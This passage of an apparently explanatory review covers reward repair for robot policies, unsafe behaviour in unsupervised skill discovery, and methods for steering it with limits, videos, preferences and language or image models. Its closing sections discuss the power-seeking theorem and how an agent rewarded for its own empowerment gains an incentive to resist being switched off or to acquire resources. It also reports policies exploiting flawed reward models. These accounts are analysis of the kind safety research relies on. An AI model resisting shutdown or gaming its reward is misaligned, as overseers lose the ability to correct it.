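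On the drawer task, the repair lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while the average for successes stayed at .61. The repaired reward passed the check. After training on it, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

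In one control, rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. In another, giving zero reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so this rule would have given nearly all of them zero reward.

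The repaired reward is unaffected by what happens to objects that the instruction doesn't name, a drawback that these tasks do not expose. If the robot knocked over an unmentioned vase, the simulator would stand it up again before Robometer scored the attempt, even though the original images might have shown the damage.

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task has physical trials. The check works only for failures that somebody has anticipated, because a person or a program must label them before their scores can be compared. Training may also produce failures that the starting policy never showed. The repair needs a simulator throughout training and a record of every object's position, so a robot that learns directly in a kitchen could not use it. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples in which a robot performs the right action on the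 wrong object, but have not yet tested this.

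## Unwanted skills and attempts to steer discovery, 2018–2026

A skill-discovery agent has no instruction to follow, unlike the robot that opened the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' tests. It earns reward for behaving in distinguishable ways or for reaching a wide range of states, and falling over, hitting things or breaking them can help it do either.

### Why damage can earn more

With DIAYN's reward, permanent damage can earn more than harmless behaviour because the damage stays visible. Suppose an agent has two skills and 100 steps per episode, and the discriminator's only input is whether a vase is standing, lifted or broken. The second skill never touches the vase. The table shows the total reward for two versions of the first skill.

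| What the first skill does | Steps that identify it | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the vase for 10 steps and puts it back | 10 | 2 |
| Breaks the vase after 10 steps | 90 | 45 |

Each step that identifies the skill earns a reward of ln 2, or 0.69. The totals are lower than these rewards alone would give because a standing vase is evidence for the second skill. Putting the vase back lowers the reward because it removes the evidence of which skill is running.

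METRA would count the breakage as at most one time step, but its reward for distance has a different side effect, because a robot can cross the floor by rolling as well as by walking. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that METRA's simulated four-legged robot moved mainly by rolling. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) found that METRA's skills made a camera-based version of the half-cheetah flip over in more than 70% of episodes. A physical robot might break if it moved in these ways.

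### Harm during training and harm afterwards

A robot can cause harm while it explores, and it can also finish training with harmful skills that later tasks reuse. Preventing one doesn't necessarily prevent the other.

In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), Kim, Kwon and colleagues measured how unsafe skills affect later tasks. Their simulated two-armed robot first learned skills for moving a box on a table. A second policy then used those skills to move the box to chosen positions and orientations, with a reward that ignored safety. With skills from ordinary discovery, the robot broke at least one safety limit in almost every episode on all three tasks, by pressing too hard or pushing the box out of reach.

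Their own method produced much safer skills, but it learned what was unsafe from violations in 16,000 simulated copies of the scene. On a physical robot, those violations would have been real collisions. Other methods also fail to prevent unsafe behaviour early in training. Some let the agent practise without guidance at first, because its early behaviour is too incoherent for people to judge. Others guide it from the start but only withhold reward when it falls, which doesn't stop an untrained robot from falling.

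### Safety limits

Kim, Kwon and colleagues' method, SASD, maximises the usual diversity objective under a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; I(S,S';Z)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\text{unsafe}(s)\,]<\varepsilon$$

Here unsafe(s) is 1 if a state breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. A person set five limits:

- no joint beyond 95% of its range
- no joint faster than 10 radians per second
- no contact force of 100 newtons or more
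- no hand faster than 2 metres per second
- no box outside the robot's reach

Checking only the current state would be too late for a robot that is about to hit something. SASD therefore trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{unsafe}(s)+\big(1-\text{unsafe}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

If γ is 0.9 and a collision is certain in three steps, Q is 0.9³, or 0.73, so Q signals the risk before the impact. Training subtracts λ(Q − ε) from the policy's objective and raises λ while the estimated risk exceeds ε.

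During training, the robot ran random sequences of three skills, each for 100 steps. With longer sequences, the share of safe episodes fell gradually but stayed above 90%. The reward for diversity showed no clear relation to the safety rate, though Kim and colleagues do not expect this to hold for every robot or set of limits. The robot also learned later tasks faster with the safe skills, probably because the second policy had fewer useless behaviours to search through.

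The constraint is an average, which could hide a dangerous skill. If an agent uses 50 skills equally often and one is unsafe in every state, the average is only 0.02. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which teaches skills to physical robots, applies its safety constraint to each skill separately. It also trains the policy partly on experience generated by a learned world model. Both constraints still protect only against dangers that someone has listed and that the robot can measure.

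### Expert data that marks what matters

Listing dangers doesn't make the remaining skills useful. To address this, Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, trained a classifier to distinguish an expert's recorded states from those of a random policy. Their expert was an agent already trained on the task reward. The classifier's only input was a projection of the state consisting of three or five weighted sums of its measurements. They then discarded the classifier and gave the same projection to DIAYN's discriminator. This is "DIAYN+prior" with a learned feature instead of a hand-chosen one.

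The table shows how far 50 skills moved three simulated robots along the usual running direction, averaged over five training runs. Negative numbers mean backward movement.

| Robot | DIAYN, lowest to highest | With a five-number projection |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −9.7 to 76.6 | −129.0 to 121.2 |
| Hopper | −1.0 to 3.7 | −3.1 to 7.0 |
| Ant | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

The projection helped the half-cheetah and the hopper, but the typical skill still hardly moved, and the half-cheetah's median displacement was 0.7. Its fastest skills ran backwards as readily as forwards, although the expert ran forwards. The expert data identified speed as a feature worth varying, but not which speeds were good. The same would apply to a safety-related feature. If the expert always kept its hands away from a person, the projection might include the distance to that person, and hitting the person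 would then count as a distinct skill.

On the ant, the projection captured the speeds of eight joints as well as forward speed. Twitching one joint is much easier than walking, and the two could look alike in the projection. The discriminator still identified some sets of skills with more than 90% accuracy, so a high diversity score did not reveal the problem.

### Videos of what to do and what to avoid

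DoDont, the method in *Do's and Don'ts*, labels behaviour as wanted or unwanted. A person supplies four videos of each, and a classifier learns to tell them apart from pairs of neighbouring frames. Its output p, between 0 and 1, then multiplies METRA's reward:

$$r=p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\!\top}z$$

If walking has p = 0.9 and rolling has p = 0.1, multiplying METRA's reward by p gives an agent 0.9 for a full step in the skill's direction when it walks, 0.1 when it rolls, and nothing when it stands still. Adding p to the reward would give the agent 0.9 per step for standing in a good posture, and none of the additive versions that Kim and colleagues tried worked as well as multiplying.

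METRA's rewards for going out and coming back cancel, but they may not once they are multiplied by weights. For example, if walking ten steps out earns 9 and rolling back loses only 1, the round trip earns 8. Walking straight on earns more per step on open ground, but if a wall blocks the way, repeating the round trip could become the most rewarding behaviour available. Kim and colleagues also derived a version that keeps the cancellation by using p as the limit on distances in the embedding. It learned more slowly, because p affected the policy only after the embedding had adapted.

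The four-legged robot learned to run upright when given videos of running as good examples and random movements as bad ones, and it covered more ground than with METRA. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. One video of each kind was enough to teach some running, but training without bad examples failed.

Kim and colleagues also tried hand-written scores in place of the classifier. These worked better for avoiding a forbidden area, where the score is 1 inside the safe half and 0 outside. They worked worse for getting the camera-based cheetah to run without flipping, because normal running sometimes triggered the penalty for flips. Videos are therefore most useful when a person can recognise the behaviour but can't easily write a rule for it. The videos had to come from the same simulated environment, and people working with a new physical robot may not have equivalent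 footage.

### Comparisons between attempts

People can also judge behaviour as it appears, which may catch dangers that nobody listed beforehand. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of attempts, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They scaled its score r̂ to lie between 0 and 1 and allowed skills to specialise only within the preferred region:

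$$\hat S=\{\,s:\hat r(s)\ge\beta\,\}$$

The threshold β sets how much diversity to give up. On a half-cheetah that was supposed to run backwards, a low β produced skills that covered only short distances, while a high β produced skills that went farther but resembled each other. The skills' speeds varied most at β = 0.5. A program simulated the human preferences in these tests.

Specifying a region of good destinations does not constrain the route. For example, a robot could carry a glass of water to the right table while moving on its back. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore applied the learned preference at every step. Their method, HaSD, weights this preference by α and adds it to LSD's reward for distance travelled.

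The method was tested in a round room with four hazardous areas. After skill discovery, a second policy, which had no information about the hazards, used the skills to reach 1,000 random goals. SMERL, one of the comparison methods, first trains for high reward and then looks for variety among the good policies.

| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
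| LSD, no human guidance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD nearly halved LSD's safety cost, with a success rate one percentage point lower. SMERL was safer still but covered too little of the room to reach many goals. Starting with diversity and then correcting it therefore kept more of the useful skills than starting with safety and adding diversity.

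HaSD's weight α needs tuning, which would normally require a new training run for each value. A variant trains one policy on many values of α, so the user can choose a value after training. At α = 0 the skills ignore the hazards, and as α rises the skills avoid the hazards but cover less of the room.

With three more complicated robots, LSD caused little harm because it barely learned to move, so low harm doesn't always indicate good guidance. Another test simulated a preference for pushing a box far from its starting place. With every robot, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD did, so guidance can increase the kind of diversity people care about.

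The amount of feedback matters too. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's. The researchers, who knew the task well, made 1,400 real judgements themselves in an hour and trained a reward model on them to replace a person during skill discovery. The results were similar to those with perfect simulated preferences, but noisier. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, 2026) presents a later method that lets the agent explore first and uses human judgement only on request.

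### Guidance from language and image models

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, replaced human judgements with a prompt. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, describes each state according to the prompt, and a second model turns the descriptions into embeddings. The distance between two states is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings, calculated as in the CLIP reward. The agent earns reward for travelling far by this measure, so a movement that leaves the description unchanged earns nothing. For a robot arm, the prompt instructed the model to describe the distance between the gripper and a cube and, once the gripper arrived, how far the cube had moved, so waving the arm about no longer counted as diversity.

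The arm's skills moved the cube by half a metre on average, five times as far as those of the next best method. In another test, prompts for north, south, east and west each confined the ant to the chosen half of the floor. The arm kept the cube in the right half but did not reach all of it. The method needs exact measurements of the scene and a program that puts them into words. Its guidance also ignores anything the prompt doesn't ask about, so there is no penalty for breaking a nearby vase if the prompt leaves it out.

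Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, can also use images. It multiplies METRA's reward by a score f, usually 1 for a wanted state and 0 for an unwanted one. When exact measurements of the robot are available, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring rule. For the half-cheetah, the rule gave 0 whenever the body tilted by more than 90 degrees, and the robot learned not to roll. With camera images, CLIP compares each image with two sentences, "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over", and f is 1 if the first fits better.

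FoG flipped least often among the methods that covered much ground on the camera-based cheetah. DoDont flipped in more than 35% of episodes, half METRA's rate, and all three methods covered about the same distance. A version of DoDont trained on examples labelled by CLIP, about 30% of them wrongly, flipped in 50% of episodes. These figures come from three training runs, and DoDont's competitors ran the tests.

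FoG can also steer towards a posture that is hard to define. Ten people watched videos of simulated humanoids and picked FoG's as more "twisted" than METRA's in 90% of their choices. But because FoG scores one image at a time, it may miss faults in how the robot moves between postures. Training on the scores without METRA's reward produced only static poses.

### When the guidance is wrong

A mistake in the score can affect every skill, because all of them train on it. The wrong-feature problem of learned rewards also occurred in DoDont, a method meant to make skill discovery safer. In its cheetah experiment, according to Yang and colleagues, the classifier relied on the colour of the floor to distinguish normal postures from flips. The researchers had coloured the floor to show the robot's position, and the classifier gave high scores to unwanted postures it had not seen in the videos.

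Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of errors by deliberately reversing FoG's score with probability b. At b = 0.2, a normal posture has an average weight of 0.8 and a flip has 0.2. At b = 0.5, both have 0.5, so the guidance contains no information. As b rose, the robot flipped more often, but its coverage stayed at 29 until b = 0.5, where it fell only to 26.7. Coverage, the usual measure of success in skill discovery, would hardly have shown that the guidance had failed.

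As with the human judges of the grasping robot in 2017, a systematic error, such as one tied to floor colour, could do more harm than random errors. The experiments with few human comparisons also tested weak guidance rather than consistently wrong guidance. A stricter test would introduce a known systematic error and count how many skills show the behaviour it favours, much as Luo and colleagues tracked openings of the wrong drawer.

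### What each kind of steering costs

The studies used different robots and measures, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing their figures. The studies do show what people had to supply and how skill diversity changed.

| Method | Human input | Unwanted behaviour | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASD | Five measurable limits | From almost every episode to under 10% | No clear loss |
| Expert projection | Ten expert recordings per robot | Not measured | Wider range of speeds on two robots out of three |
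| DoDont | Eight videos | Half as many episodes with flips as METRA | Similar coverage |
| Preferred region | Comparisons, simulated in the tests | Controls destinations but not routes | Loses everything outside the region |
| HaSD | Comparisons, 1,400 an hour | Safety cost down 44% | One point fewer goals reached |
| Language distance | A prompt and a program that describes states | Ant stayed in the chosen half | Loses the other half, but moves objects further |
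| FoG | Two sentences or a request for a scoring rule | Far fewer flips than METRA | Similar coverage |

Most of the measured losses are small, partly because flipping and running cover the same ground. Forbidding flips therefore lowers a coverage score only slightly, whereas forbidding half the floor removes half the coverage by design.

### Increasing a person's options

All these methods require someone to describe what is wanted or unwanted. Another proposal avoids this by using *empowerment*, which measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. It matters whose empowerment the agent increases.

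Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, proposed that an assistant should increase the person's empowerment. An assistant that guesses a person's goal can get in the way if it guesses wrong or if the true goal isn't on its list, whereas opening a blocked passage helps with any goal on the other side. Because empowerment is hard to compute for continuous movement, they estimated it from how widely the outcomes of random actions spread. Their assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft without being told where they wanted to land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger problems, including a cooperative cooking game.

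The proposal assumes that more options are better for the person, whatever the options are. Belikov points out that an agent seeking its own empowerment may get stuck on a switch with many settings, because each setting is a predictable, distinct outcome. An assistant seeking to increase a person's empowerment could make the same mistake. Opening a door that doubles the number of rooms within reach adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the person's empowerment, while a panel with 1,000 light settings adds up to 6.91. A designer could count only the person's position in the building, but that again requires knowing what the person cares about.

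### The power-seeking objection

Critics of empowerment as a goal also point to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, there is a 75% chance that the best outcome is one of the three. Turner and colleagues define power as the value an agent can achieve, averaged over such possible rewards. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 after being switched off and 0.75 after staying on.

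The proof concerns optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries and a finite number of fully observable states. It does not predict what a particular robot will do, because trained agents may not be optimal and designers don't choose rewards at random. An agent rewarded for its *own* empowerment has a direct incentive to stay on, regardless of the theorem, because being switched off leaves it only one possible outcome and therefore zero empowerment. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had considered the opposite, penalising an agent's own empowerment to limit side effects.

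Supporters of assistance can reply that the assistant increases the person's empowerment, not its own. Switching the assistant off is one of the person's options, so the assistant has a reason to preserve it. But that reason may be weak, because if the person can already bring about 100 other outcomes, a working off switch adds only ln(101/100), or about 0.01, to their empowerment. The assistant might also gain control of tools or resources to expand the person's options. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether it would, because the theorem concerns most objectives and human empowerment is one particular objective.

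A further objection is that an assistant can disempower one person by empowering another, even if it seeks no power for itself. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) placed an assistant in grid worlds with two people and trained it to empower one of them. In some layouts, this greatly reduced the other person's influence and reward. Suppose the assisted person can reach two rooms and the other can reach four, and the assistant then moves a trolley so that the assisted person can reach four rooms and the other only one. If empowerment is measured as the natural log of the number of reachable rooms, the assisted person's rises from 0.69 to 1.39, while the other's falls from 1.39 to 0.

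An assistant maximising the sum of the two would reject the move, because it lowers the total from 2.08 to 1.39. Belikov notes that joint empowerment does not arise automatically when agents each pursue their own empowerment, and that they may compete or dominate instead. In the grid worlds, training the assistant on joint empowerment reduced the harm to the second person, but the person it was meant to assist earned less reward.
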